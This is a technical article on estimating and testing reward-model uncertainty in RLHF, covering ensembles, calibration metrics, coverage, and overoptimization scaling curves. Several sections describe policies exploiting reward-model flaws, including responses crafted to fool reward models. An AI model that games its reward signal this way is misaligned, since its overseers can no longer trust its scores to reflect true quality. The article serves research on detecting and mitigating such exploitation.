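# Testing reward-model uncertainty by its effects on policy optimization and preference querying

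## Reward models, their uncertainty estimates and why coverage is hard to check

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the response. Developers of large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. People cannot grade every response produced during this training, so developers fit a reward model to a limited number of human judgments and use it to score the rest.

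Some reward-model scores are much less reliable than others. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and their scores for a correct answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely. Several groups have built reward models that output an uncertainty estimate with each score. These estimates are hard to check because nobody observes the true reward.

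### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually do not hand out numbers. A rater sees a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one, which is easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

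Here r(x, A) is the reward of response A to prompt x, and σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to build the network, which is to replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with a new one that has a single output.

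### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use needs no further training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. KL-regularized reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, by looking for the policy π (the model in its role as a producer of responses) that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

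The first term is the average score of the policy's responses y. The second is the KL distance, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model π_ref, and τ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. Developers include this penalty because the reward model learned from a particular set of responses, and its scores should be trusted less outside that set.

Best-of-n also moves away from the starting model, by a KL distance of roughly log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 12,500 responses gives about 8.4 nats (the unit of KL distance with natural logarithms), whereas reinforcement learning runs can pass 150. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advise against using KL distance to compare the two methods.

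Both procedures search for high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A harder search finds more overrated responses. The score is therefore only a proxy reward, and overoptimization occurs when the search keeps raising it while true quality stalls or falls. A reward model can be accurate on average over its training comparisons and still fail here, because the search selects high-scoring responses rather than typical ones.

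### The gold reward

Measuring overoptimization requires some access to true quality, but collecting fresh human ratings at every step of every run would cost too much. Gao et al. instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. Gold reward typically rose at first and later fell.

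Later experiments kept the design but made the labels noisier. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In one version of the dataset they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often or more. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built their simulated rater on Google's Gemini Pro and their reward models on the much smaller Gemini Nano. The rater chooses at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

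In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and a larger reward model only for evaluation. They had trained this evaluator on the same data as the smaller models, so its errors might correlate with theirs, and they therefore added a separate language model as a second judge. The same concern applies to some degree to every experiment with a gold reward, because such an experiment can reveal where a small reward model differs from a large one but not the flaws they share.

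### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

In the simulation by Dwaracherla and colleagues, two labels for the same pair of responses agree only about 62% of the time on average, which is roughly what happens when labelers prefer one response 75% of the time. Someone who collected a million labels for such a pair would know the 75% almost exactly but would still guess a quarter of the individual labels wrong. This remaining unpredictability is label noise. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the 75% itself, which more labels would reduce.

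The distinction matters for both preference querying and policy optimization. Another label for a pair already known to be a toss-up adds almost no information, and disagreement among raters is no reason for caution if the reward itself is well estimated. The Bradley-Terry formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, explains in its appendix that the formula puts all the randomness into the rater's choice and treats the reward as a fixed number, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers instead model the reward itself as noisy, in which case a spread over rewards can reflect either kind of uncertainty.

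### Where the mean and the spread come from

The most direct way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of full reward models. Coste and colleagues train five copies of a reward model on identical data with different random seeds, which change the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They use the mean of the five scores as the reward and the variance, or ensemble disagreement, as the uncertainty. This requires training, storing and running five models.

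An ensemble of small heads takes less compute. Dwaracherla and colleagues run each response through Gemini Nano once, take the embedding (the list of numbers in the last layer that summarizes the text) and feed it to ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. During training, a penalty keeps each head near its own random starting point, so the heads still differ where the data do not constrain them. They call the result an epistemic neural network, a term for any network with an extra random input that represents uncertainty from limited data. Here, that input selects one of the ten heads.

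A Bayesian last layer needs only one head, which is linear and scores an embedding z as θ·z. It replaces the single best θ with an approximate Gaussian distribution over θ, centred on the best fit, with covariance H⁻¹. H adds up, over the training pairs, how the chosen response's embedding differed from the rejected one's. The mean score is θ·z at the best fit, and the spread is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large when z points in a direction along which the training pairs hardly differed.

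Any of these methods can yield an interval, the mean plus or minus β times the spread. Banerjee and Gopalan show why this is useful with a small example of three responses, in which the worst has the highest estimated reward and by far the widest interval. A policy that follows the estimates alone shifts towards the worst response, while one that discounts responses with wide intervals favours the other two.

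The multiplier β has to be chosen. *RewardUQ* sets it to 2 for an ensemble of heads and 0.5 for a Bayesian last layer. In textbook statistics, a multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval because theory links the spread to the error. No such link exists for ten heads whose disagreement depends on a training penalty. Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the setting that controls the diversity of their heads and kept the value at which each querying method performed best. That is a sensible way to build a good querying system, but it doesn't justify reading the spread as a margin of error.

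### Coverage and calibration

Coverage is the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes marginal coverage, which holds on average over all prompts and responses, from conditional coverage, which holds for each particular prompt and response. Intervals can have perfect marginal coverage while being too wide for ordinary responses and too narrow for unusual ones. This would be a problem here because optimization is likely to produce unusual responses.

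Calibration is the more general idea that stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. Among all the pairs for which a reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, the first response should win 70% of the time. Evaluators can check this with preference labels alone by sorting the pairs into bins by predicted probability and counting the wins in each bin. But calibration across groups of pairs doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities for individual pairs. If half of the pairs are certain wins for the first response and half are certain losses, a model that outputs 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but wrong about each one.

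### Why preference data cannot settle coverage

Computing the coverage of a reward interval requires the true reward, but a preference dataset records only which response was preferred. Even many comparisons can't determine the reward itself, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only reward differences. Adding any constant C(x) to the rewards of all responses to prompt x leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Suppose one reward model scores two responses at 3 and 2, and another scores them at −1 and −2. Both models predict the same preference probability, yet an ensemble of the two would show a large spread on each response. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking a minimum or median over an ensemble is meaningless in this situation, and they add a small training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. The penalty makes scores comparable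 across models by imposing a convention, so an interval around a single reward has a true value to cover only relative to that convention.

The unit of reward is also partly an assumption, because choices alone can't distinguish raters who are twice as decisive from rewards that are twice as far apart. Noiseless labels like those Gao and colleagues used contain even less information about scale, since they give only the order of the gold scores. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies afterwards, using labels that reflected the gold model's confidence.

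That leaves the difference in reward between two responses, or equivalently the probability that one is preferred to the other. An interval for that probability at least has a definite true value to contain, but each label is only 0 or 1. A correct interval from 0.6 to 0.8 contains neither, so comparing such intervals with labels would give a coverage of zero. Many labels for the same pair would help estimate the probability, but a typical dataset lists each pair once.

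Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that no procedure can guarantee both coverage and short intervals without assumptions about the data. The difficulty shows up in two extreme cases. In the first, every comparison is a fair coin toss. In the second, all raters would agree on the winner of each comparison, but the winners follow no pattern. If no pair appears twice, nobody can tell from the data which case produced them. A procedure with guaranteed coverage in both cases therefore has to include 0.5 in the first and the correct endpoint, 0 or 1, in the second. Barber's theorem states this precisely for data in which no pair repeats, which is nearly true of long texts. In the coin-toss case, a 95% interval must span on average at least 0.95 of the range from 0 to 1, and more data do not shorten it.

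Stronger assumptions about the reward can give shorter intervals. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and derive intervals from the large-sample behaviour of their estimator. They report that the method works well in extensive simulations, where the experimenter knows the true reward. These simulations support the mathematics but cannot show that human preferences are linear in a language model's embedding.

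Pan and colleagues instead use datasets with numeric ratings. They hold out a fifth of the training examples and set the width of their intervals to contain at least 90% of the held-out ratings. Because the ratings are observed, their coverage is easy to count. The guarantee holds only while new responses resemble the held-out ones, and Pan and colleagues concede that a severe shift during policy optimization may undermine it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe valid uncertainty estimation for rewards as largely an open problem when annotators differ and earlier answers influence which comparisons are asked next.

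Most researchers have therefore turned from intrinsic tests, which compare an uncertainty estimate directly with labels or errors, to downstream tests, which evaluate it by the results of a procedure that uses it. One such test is to optimize a policy against the proxy reward and check whether the uncertainty rises where the gold reward stops rising with the proxy. Coste and colleagues subtracted the uncertainty from the reward during optimization and measured whether the resulting policy earned more gold reward. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send to the rater, and measured how few labels it took to reach a given quality of response.

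## Coverage and usefulness as separate properties

A reward model can do well on both of these downstream tests even if its uncertainty intervals are badly wrong. Coste and colleagues leave the penalty coefficient, which sets how strongly uncertainty counts against the reward, as a free parameter, so a value picked by trial can make up for spreads that are all too small. It is just as easy to produce intervals that contain the true reward exactly as often as they should but make no difference to any decision.

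### Two definitions

Let μ(x, y) be the mean score of response y to prompt x, s(x, y) its spread, and r*(x, y) its true reward on some agreed scale. For an interval of β spreads on either side of the mean,

coverage = P( |r*(x, y) − μ(x, y)| ≤ β · s(x, y) )

The probability runs over prompts and responses from some stated distribution, and a different distribution can give a different number.

Usefulness needs a procedure as well. Take any procedure that receives μ and s and returns a result, such as a response to show or a trained policy. Then

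usefulness = E[r* of the result with s] − E[r* of the result with a constant in place of s]

For preference querying, the result is the policy a developer gets after paying for a set number of labels. Usefulness therefore depends on the procedure and how carefully it is tuned, and an estimate can be useful for one purpose but not another.

In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) built reward intervals the same way each time but varied how training used them. Their policy, the small language model GPT-2, had to pick the best candidate from a list without knowing the rule that ranked them. They tested eight versions of training with three runs each, including versions that used the lower end, midpoint or upper end of each interval as the reward. The nominal 90% intervals had an average coverage between 92.6% and 94.4% in all eight versions, but the trained policies found the best candidate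 between 20% and 39% of the time. The version with the highest coverage had the lowest accuracy. Coverage did not predict how the versions ranked on accuracy, though the exact ranking is uncertain because each version had only three runs and the standard deviation was as high as 14 points.

### What each use takes from the estimate

Suppose a developer scores responses by μ − λs² and finds the coefficient λ by trial. Now multiply every spread by the same positive factor c:

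μ − λ(cs)² = μ − (λc²)s²

With the rescaled spreads, a coefficient of λ gives every response the score that λc² would have given it with the original ones. As λ runs through all positive values, so does λc². The two sets of spreads therefore offer the developer the same menu of objectives, and the best policy on the menu is the same too. If the penalty is λs rather than λs², the factor is c instead of c². So a tuned penalty needs the spread only up to a common factor, and spreads that are a hundred times too small do no harm as long as the search over coefficients reaches far enough. (In practice it may not. An experiment that tries two uncertainty methods at the same three or four coefficients is partly a comparison of their units.)

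Querying by highest uncertainty depends only on how pairs of responses are ordered by uncertainty. Let u be the uncertainty of a pair and g any strictly increasing function. The pair with the largest u also has the largest g(u), so the rater receives the same pair under either measure. Similarly, an alarm that goes off when u exceeds a threshold t has the same hits and false alarms as one that goes off when g(u) exceeds g(t), because u > t exactly when g(u) > g(t). A penalty also depends on the sizes of the uncertainties, since replacing the standard deviation with the variance keeps the order but changes how much each response loses relative to the others.

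In offline reinforcement learning, an agent practises in a simulator learned from a fixed dataset, and developers penalize it for going where the simulator is unsure. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six such penalties with the simulator's true errors. On a simulated one-legged robot, a penalty based on the largest predicted noise had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the error, and the ensemble variance had 0.79. The linear correlations were further apart, at 0.41 and 0.59, and Lu and colleagues noticed that many values of the first penalty were bunched at the top of its range. The two measures would be fairly similar at flagging errors but would act quite differently as penalties.

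The invariance for querying applies to the uncertainty of the pair, which is not always a simple function of the two responses' spreads. *RewardUQ* and others build it from separate intervals. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead computes the variance, across ten reward heads, of the difference between the accepted and rejected responses' scores. Taking the difference removes any constant that a head adds to all responses to a prompt. Such constants inflate the spreads. If they are unrelated to the heads' other disagreements, they add the same amount to s² for every response to the prompt. Their contribution to a penalty on s² therefore lowers all the responses' scores equally and does not affect the choice between them.

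A coefficient fixed in advance, unlike a tuned one, cannot compensate for uncertainty estimates that are uniformly too large or too small. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a coefficient from the strength of the KL penalty and suspect that the freely tuned coefficients of earlier work "may be absorbing miscalibration".

The method of Pan and colleagues also has no coefficient to tune. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how hard training pushes the policy towards or away from each response. Pan and colleagues multiply it by

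signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

and compute the noise variance from the width of each response's interval. Halve all the widths and the weights change. Correct coverage doesn't guarantee correct weights either. Their formula divides the full width of the interval by a quantile of the normal distribution, whereas for Gaussian noise the half-width divided by that quantile gives the standard deviation. Perfect intervals would thus produce a noise variance four times too large.

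A theoretical argument supports calibration in cases like these. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that calibrated predictors guarantee better decisions than miscalibrated ones with the same power to discriminate between cases. It disputes Perdomo and Recht's view that calibration is mainly valuable for communication. This is consistent with the invariance of a tuned penalty, because a decision rule that takes the estimates at face value makes worse decisions when they are miscalibrated, while tuning adjusts the rule to fit the estimates.

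The most demanding use of uncertainty estimates is posterior sampling, which draws a plausible reward for each response from its estimated distribution and selects the response with the highest draw. How often a response with a lower mean is selected depends on the scale of the spreads and on the correlations between rewards. Correlations matter because uncertainty that shifts two responses' rewards equally does not change their order.

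### A worked example

Response A has a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 0.8, and response B has a mean of 1.7 and a spread of 0.2. Assume these spreads are correct, meaning that each true reward has a Gaussian distribution with the given mean and with the spread as its standard deviation. The score is the mean minus the coefficient times the squared spread.

| Reported spreads (A, B) | Coefficient | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
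|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.66 | B | 95% |
| 0.4, 0.1 | 1 | 1.84 | 1.69 | A | 67% |
| 0.4, 0.1 | 4 | 1.36 | 1.66 | B | 67% |

Halving the reported spreads changes the choice from B to A. It also makes the intervals too narrow. They still extend 1.96 reported spreads to either side of the mean, but that is now only 0.98 true spreads, so they cover a Gaussian variable about 67% of the time. Raising the coefficient to 4 restores both scores exactly, and therefore the choice of B, but coverage stays at 67%. More generally, halving the spreads doubles the coefficient above which B wins.

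A has the higher expected reward, and B wins only because the rule is cautious. The example shows that a developer who has settled on some degree of caution can achieve it with either set of spreads.

Halving the spreads affects the other uses as the general argument predicts. A is the more uncertain response both before and after, so a rule that selects the most uncertain response still selects A. Posterior sampling with independent draws picks B about 36% of the time with the correct spreads and 23% with the halved ones.

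A tuned penalty can make the same choice with 67% coverage, but the developer loses a guarantee about the result. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, considers an agent that cares about the result it can count on rather than the average. Suppose a set of possible states contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and the agent picks the action whose worst result within that set is best. Then the actual result is at least as good as that worst case with probability at least 1 − α, because the result cannot be worse than the worst case whenever the true state is in the set.

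Applied to A and B, this means choosing the response with the higher lower bound. With the correct spreads, the bounds are 0.43 for A and 1.31 for B, and B's true reward has a 97.5% chance of exceeding its bound. With the halved spreads, the bounds are 1.22 and 1.50. The rule still picks B, but B's true reward has only an 84% chance of exceeding 1.50. This would mislead anyone who relied on the bound itself, for instance to decide whether B was good enough to release without review.

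Even correct intervals guarantee less when a search chooses among the responses. Simeone's set has to contain the whole state, which here means the true rewards of all the candidates at once. Separate 95% intervals don't achieve that for a large number of responses. Among 12,500, about 310 would have a lower bound above their true reward, and a search for the highest lower bound will tend to select one of those.

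### Correct coverage without any use

The opposite case is easy to construct in a simulation with known rewards. An evaluator measures the errors |r* − μ| on a large sample of responses, finds the value w that 95% of the errors do not exceed, and gives every response the interval μ ± w. By construction, these intervals have 95% coverage on responses like those in the sample.

Because this interval has the same width w for every response, it changes no choice within a prompt. A penalty of λw² lowers all scores equally, so best-of-n sampling returns the same response. In reinforcement learning, the average score of every policy drops by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. All pairs tie for most uncertain, which makes active querying random, and an alarm based on the width flags either every response or none. Pan and colleagues point out that their method reduces to ordinary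 GRPO when noise is equal across a group. However, the constant weight still shrinks the updates for prompts whose responses have similar scores, so it can change how much the policy learns from one prompt relative to another.

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, sort predictions into bins by their stated spread and compare the spread in each bin with the actual root-mean-square error. A model that gives every prediction the same spread gets a perfect score if that spread equals the overall root-mean-square error. They therefore also report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the spreads divided by their mean, which is zero if all spreads are equal. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) uses the same two measures and calls such constant estimates "clearly not very useful".

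But variation in the stated spread is not by itself evidence of quality. Levi and colleagues construct a model whose spread varies at random, independently of its errors, yet whose intervals have exactly the right coverage at every level. The true values follow a standard normal distribution. For each case, the model takes the absolute value of an independent normal draw and uses it as the scale of a Cauchy distribution centered at zero. Since the ratio of two independent normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, every stated percentile is correct on average. The 95% interval extends 12.7 times the random scale in each direction, so it is far too wide in most cases and too narrow in a few. A penalty based on these spreads would be worse than a constant one, because it would add noise to the choice of response.

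The binned comparison exposes the random spreads because the actual error is the same in every bin. However, a model can pass it with poor predictions. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) notes that a model that predicts zero for everything is perfectly calibrated in this sense as long as its variance correctly reflects the size of its errors.

Pan and colleagues came close to directly testing the constant interval on reward data. They ranked test responses by estimated uncertainty, kept the more certain half and measured how well the reward model predicted the datasets' ratings in that half. The interval methods they compared all aimed at 90% coverage. One baseline was split conformal prediction, which guarantees marginal coverage on data like the calibration set and in its standard form gives every response an interval of the same width. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained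 37.8% of the variance in ratings in the half selected by split conformal prediction, 35.7% in a random half and 54.3% in the half selected by Pan and colleagues' own method, whose interval widths depend on the response. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets. On UltraFeedback, for example, the figures were 60.9%, 56.3% and 79.4%, in the same order.

### Where tuning cannot help

If the spreads are right up to a constant factor, a suitable penalty coefficient exists, because adjusting the coefficient can cancel that factor. To find it, the developer has to produce a policy for each candidate coefficient and measure the policy's true reward, which is easy in an experiment with a gold model but expensive with human raters.

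Someone with access to true rewards could also correct the spreads directly. Levi and colleagues do this by multiplying every spread by one number, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the true values in a held-out sample. In the example with A and B, that number would be about 2, and a coefficient of 1 would then select B again. Tuning the coefficient adjusts the same quantity as correcting the scale, but it doesn't fix the intervals.

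Neither works if the error in the spreads differs from one kind of response to another. Add a response C with a mean of 1.9 and a spread of 0.4, and suppose that A is the product of heavy optimization. The reward model gives the right spreads for the ordinary responses B and C but gives 0.4 for A instead of 0.8. With the correct spreads and a coefficient of 1, C would score highest at 1.74, ahead of B at 1.66 and A at 1.36. With the reported spreads, A and C receive the same penalty, so A leads C by 0.1 at every coefficient and C is never selected. Raising the coefficient above 2.5 only changes the selection from A to B.

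Coverage is a concern in policy optimization because optimization changes the mix of responses. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how such a shift affects coverage, though for a robot rather than a reward model. They took a fixed model that predicts what a robot arm will see after its next movement and calibrated its 90% intervals on one mix of recorded movements. Then they tested it on mixes with a growing share of large movements. Coverage fell from 90.2% with no shift to 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0%.

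Mittal and Gupta restored coverage to about 91% by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resembled the new mix. Lee and colleagues similarly reweight calibration data for rewards, using a classifier that they fit at every training step to tell the current policy's responses from the original ones. Both methods need calibration examples that resemble the new data. In the robot experiment, the heaviest reweighting reduced the 500 calibration examples to the equivalent of 73. If an optimized response resembled nothing in the calibration set, there would be no relevant examples to reweight.

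Lu and colleagues found that the ranking of errors by uncertainty can also deteriorate. They selected policies that exploited flaws in the learned simulator and examined the errors along the paths these policies took. For a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.60 on these paths, compared with 0.82 on data from ordinary policies. For the one-legged robot, it hardly changed (0.77 against 0.79). So even an alarm, which needs only this ranking, may or may not still work after optimization.

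Language models may show a similar pattern in the opposite direction. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold model and compared their disagreement with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, and disagreement became informative only when it was high, as it was for responses that another model had produced to fool the reward model. The paper concludes that penalizing disagreement throughout training may add noise. The correlation with gold score doesn't quite test this, because a penalty should target overrated responses, which are not necessarily bad. But it suggests that the same difference in disagreement can be informative in one range and uninformative in another, which a single coefficient cannot show.

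The worst case for an ensemble is an error that all its members share. If they all overrate a response by the same amount, their disagreement is zero, and so is a penalty based on it, whatever the coefficient. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) is about the part of the error that remains after averaging and that a search with a limited budget can exploit.

### The intrinsic metrics of *RewardUQ*

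Since true rewards are so hard to come by, there is an obvious attraction in metrics that need only preference labels. *RewardUQ* uses three of them. The first is the expected calibration error, which ignores the uncertainty estimate. It averages the gap between predicted probability and outcome over bins of comparisons with similar predictions, with n for the total number of comparisons:

ECE = Σ (comparisons in bin / n) · |observed win rate − average predicted probability|

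The second metric, the expected bound calibration error, concerns the intervals. *RewardUQ* first turns two reward intervals into bounds on the preference probability. The upper bound sets the top of A's interval against the bottom of B's, and the lower bound does the reverse. With a multiplier of 2, the intervals in the example run from 0.4 to 3.6 for A and from 1.3 to 2.1 for B. The largest plausible lead for A is 2.3 and the smallest is −1.7, so the probability that raters prefer A lies somewhere between 15% and 91%. *RewardUQ* then sorts the comparisons by their lower bounds and computes

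EBCE = Σ (comparisons in bin / n) · max(average lower bound − observed win rate, 0)

An analogous sum penalizes upper bounds that fall below the observed win rate. The two sums are equal because the evaluation includes every comparison twice, once in each order.

The maximum with zero makes this a one-sided test, which penalizes a lower bound only if it is too high. A reward model that reports a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 for every win rate therefore has zero error, because no win rate can fall outside that range. Its intervals get a perfect score even though they contain no information.

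At the other extreme, a model whose intervals have zero width has bounds equal to its predictions. Its bound error is then exactly half its expected calibration error, because reversing the order of a pair turns an overestimate into an underestimate, and only overestimates count. A reward model with good point predictions can therefore do well on this metric without expressing any uncertainty. The metric can detect bounds that are too narrow for the model's average errors, but it does not measure the coverage of individual probabilities, for the same reasons that coverage is hard to check.

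The third metric, the ranking score, does penalize excessive width. It calls a comparison confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap. Let w be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, CT the share that are confident and right, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. Then

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw)

With α = 0, the score depends only on how confidence differs between right and wrong answers, and with α = 1 it is CT − CF. *RewardUQ* uses 0.2 as a compromise. A model that gets 80% of comparisons right scores 0 if its intervals are infinitely wide, because it is confident in none of its answers, and 0.40 if they have zero width, because it is confident in all of them. The score rises to 0.46 if the model is confident in 60% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones, and falls to 0.20 if it is confident in a random half of each.

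So the ranking score rewards intervals that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to usefulness than either calibration error, but it also depends on the scale of the spreads. Shrinking all the spreads by the same factor separates more intervals and changes the score, but doesn't change the best policy under a tuned penalty. The multipliers that *RewardUQ* sets by hand for each method therefore affect the ranking, though they wouldn't matter to a developer who tunes the penalty coefficient.

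*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training and querying and compares four methods on these metrics alone. The methods are an ensemble of small heads, a Bayesian last layer, an ensemble of eight adapters (small trainable additions throughout the network), and a method that switches off random units of a single model so that its scores vary. The models started either from the general-purpose Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from existing reward models built on Qwen 3 and trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The final test was RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons.

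The methods were similarly calibrated. For the two models examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Some of this similarity may be due to the selection procedure, which held every method to the same calibration limits. For each method, *RewardUQ* discarded all settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data, then chose the remaining setting with the best ranking score.

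The ranking scores differed more, but no method scored highest in every setting. The Bayesian last layer led in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effect. The Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of heads both use embeddings from a language model they leave unchanged, and they gained a great deal when that model had already been trained to score responses. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. At 32 billion parameters, bound error also rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on a general-purpose model, possibly because of overfitting.

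## Whether uncertainty predicts the fall in gold reward

The fixed set of comparisons in *RewardUQ* contains no responses from an optimized policy. A developer training a policy needs to know whether the reward model's uncertainty predicts when further training will start to lower true quality. Any test of this depends on how gold reward changes during optimization.

### The curves and their peaks

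Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each method of optimization. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Both constants are positive, and their values depend on the method and the reward model. The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines the losses that later exceed them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold when d is very small.

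These experiments used GPT-3 models, but the same shape appears elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and the formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic.

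Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where gold reward equals a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where gold reward equals b·d.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL distance of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147, where gold reward is 1. Gold reward declines slowly at first, to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and would return to zero at about 24 million responses.

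The location of the peak is much more sensitive to the constants in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because the value of d at the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 2 to d = 2.5, but it moves the reinforcement learning peak from about 20 to about 55. A rough estimate of the constants is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training, which is one reason to want a warning signal from the reward model itself.

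### Why gold reward falls at all

Ordinary noise in the reward model does not make gold reward fall. Suppose that proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues show that a response whose proxy score is s above average then has an expected gold reward of

s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

above average. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The gap between proxy and gold widens as the search continues, but gold reward keeps rising.

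Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it saw. They link the constant b to failures of this kind and interpret the shortfall in a as the effect of ordinary noise, which would not by itself make gold reward fall. An uncertainty estimate could therefore track the gap between proxy and gold reward accurately without predicting whether gold reward is about to fall.

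The amount of preference data also matters. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for its effect, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that fit explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for the square root of M.

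Aouad and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Their simplified model treats rewards as independent Gaussian variables, so the comparisons give no information about any other response. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best response it has data on, and the expected maximum of m standard Gaussian variables is about √(2 log m). Separately, a KL budget of K nats limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. They conclude that the budget should grow in step with log M, by 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. Their fits test the height of the peak but not this rule.

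### What a useful warning has to do

Uncertainty is useful for deciding when to stop optimization only if it rises before gold reward peaks. To guide training or selection as well, it must identify the responses whose proxy scores are inflated. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that for best-of-n, uncertainty should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, so that subtracting it from the proxy score lowers inflated scores and barely changes the scores of good responses.

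Uncertainty must also predict the fall better than KL distance, which is a strong predictor and takes almost no compute to calculate. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, changing the size of the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL distance. Gold reward also peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. A developer could therefore find the peak once and stop later runs at that distance, without estimating uncertainty.

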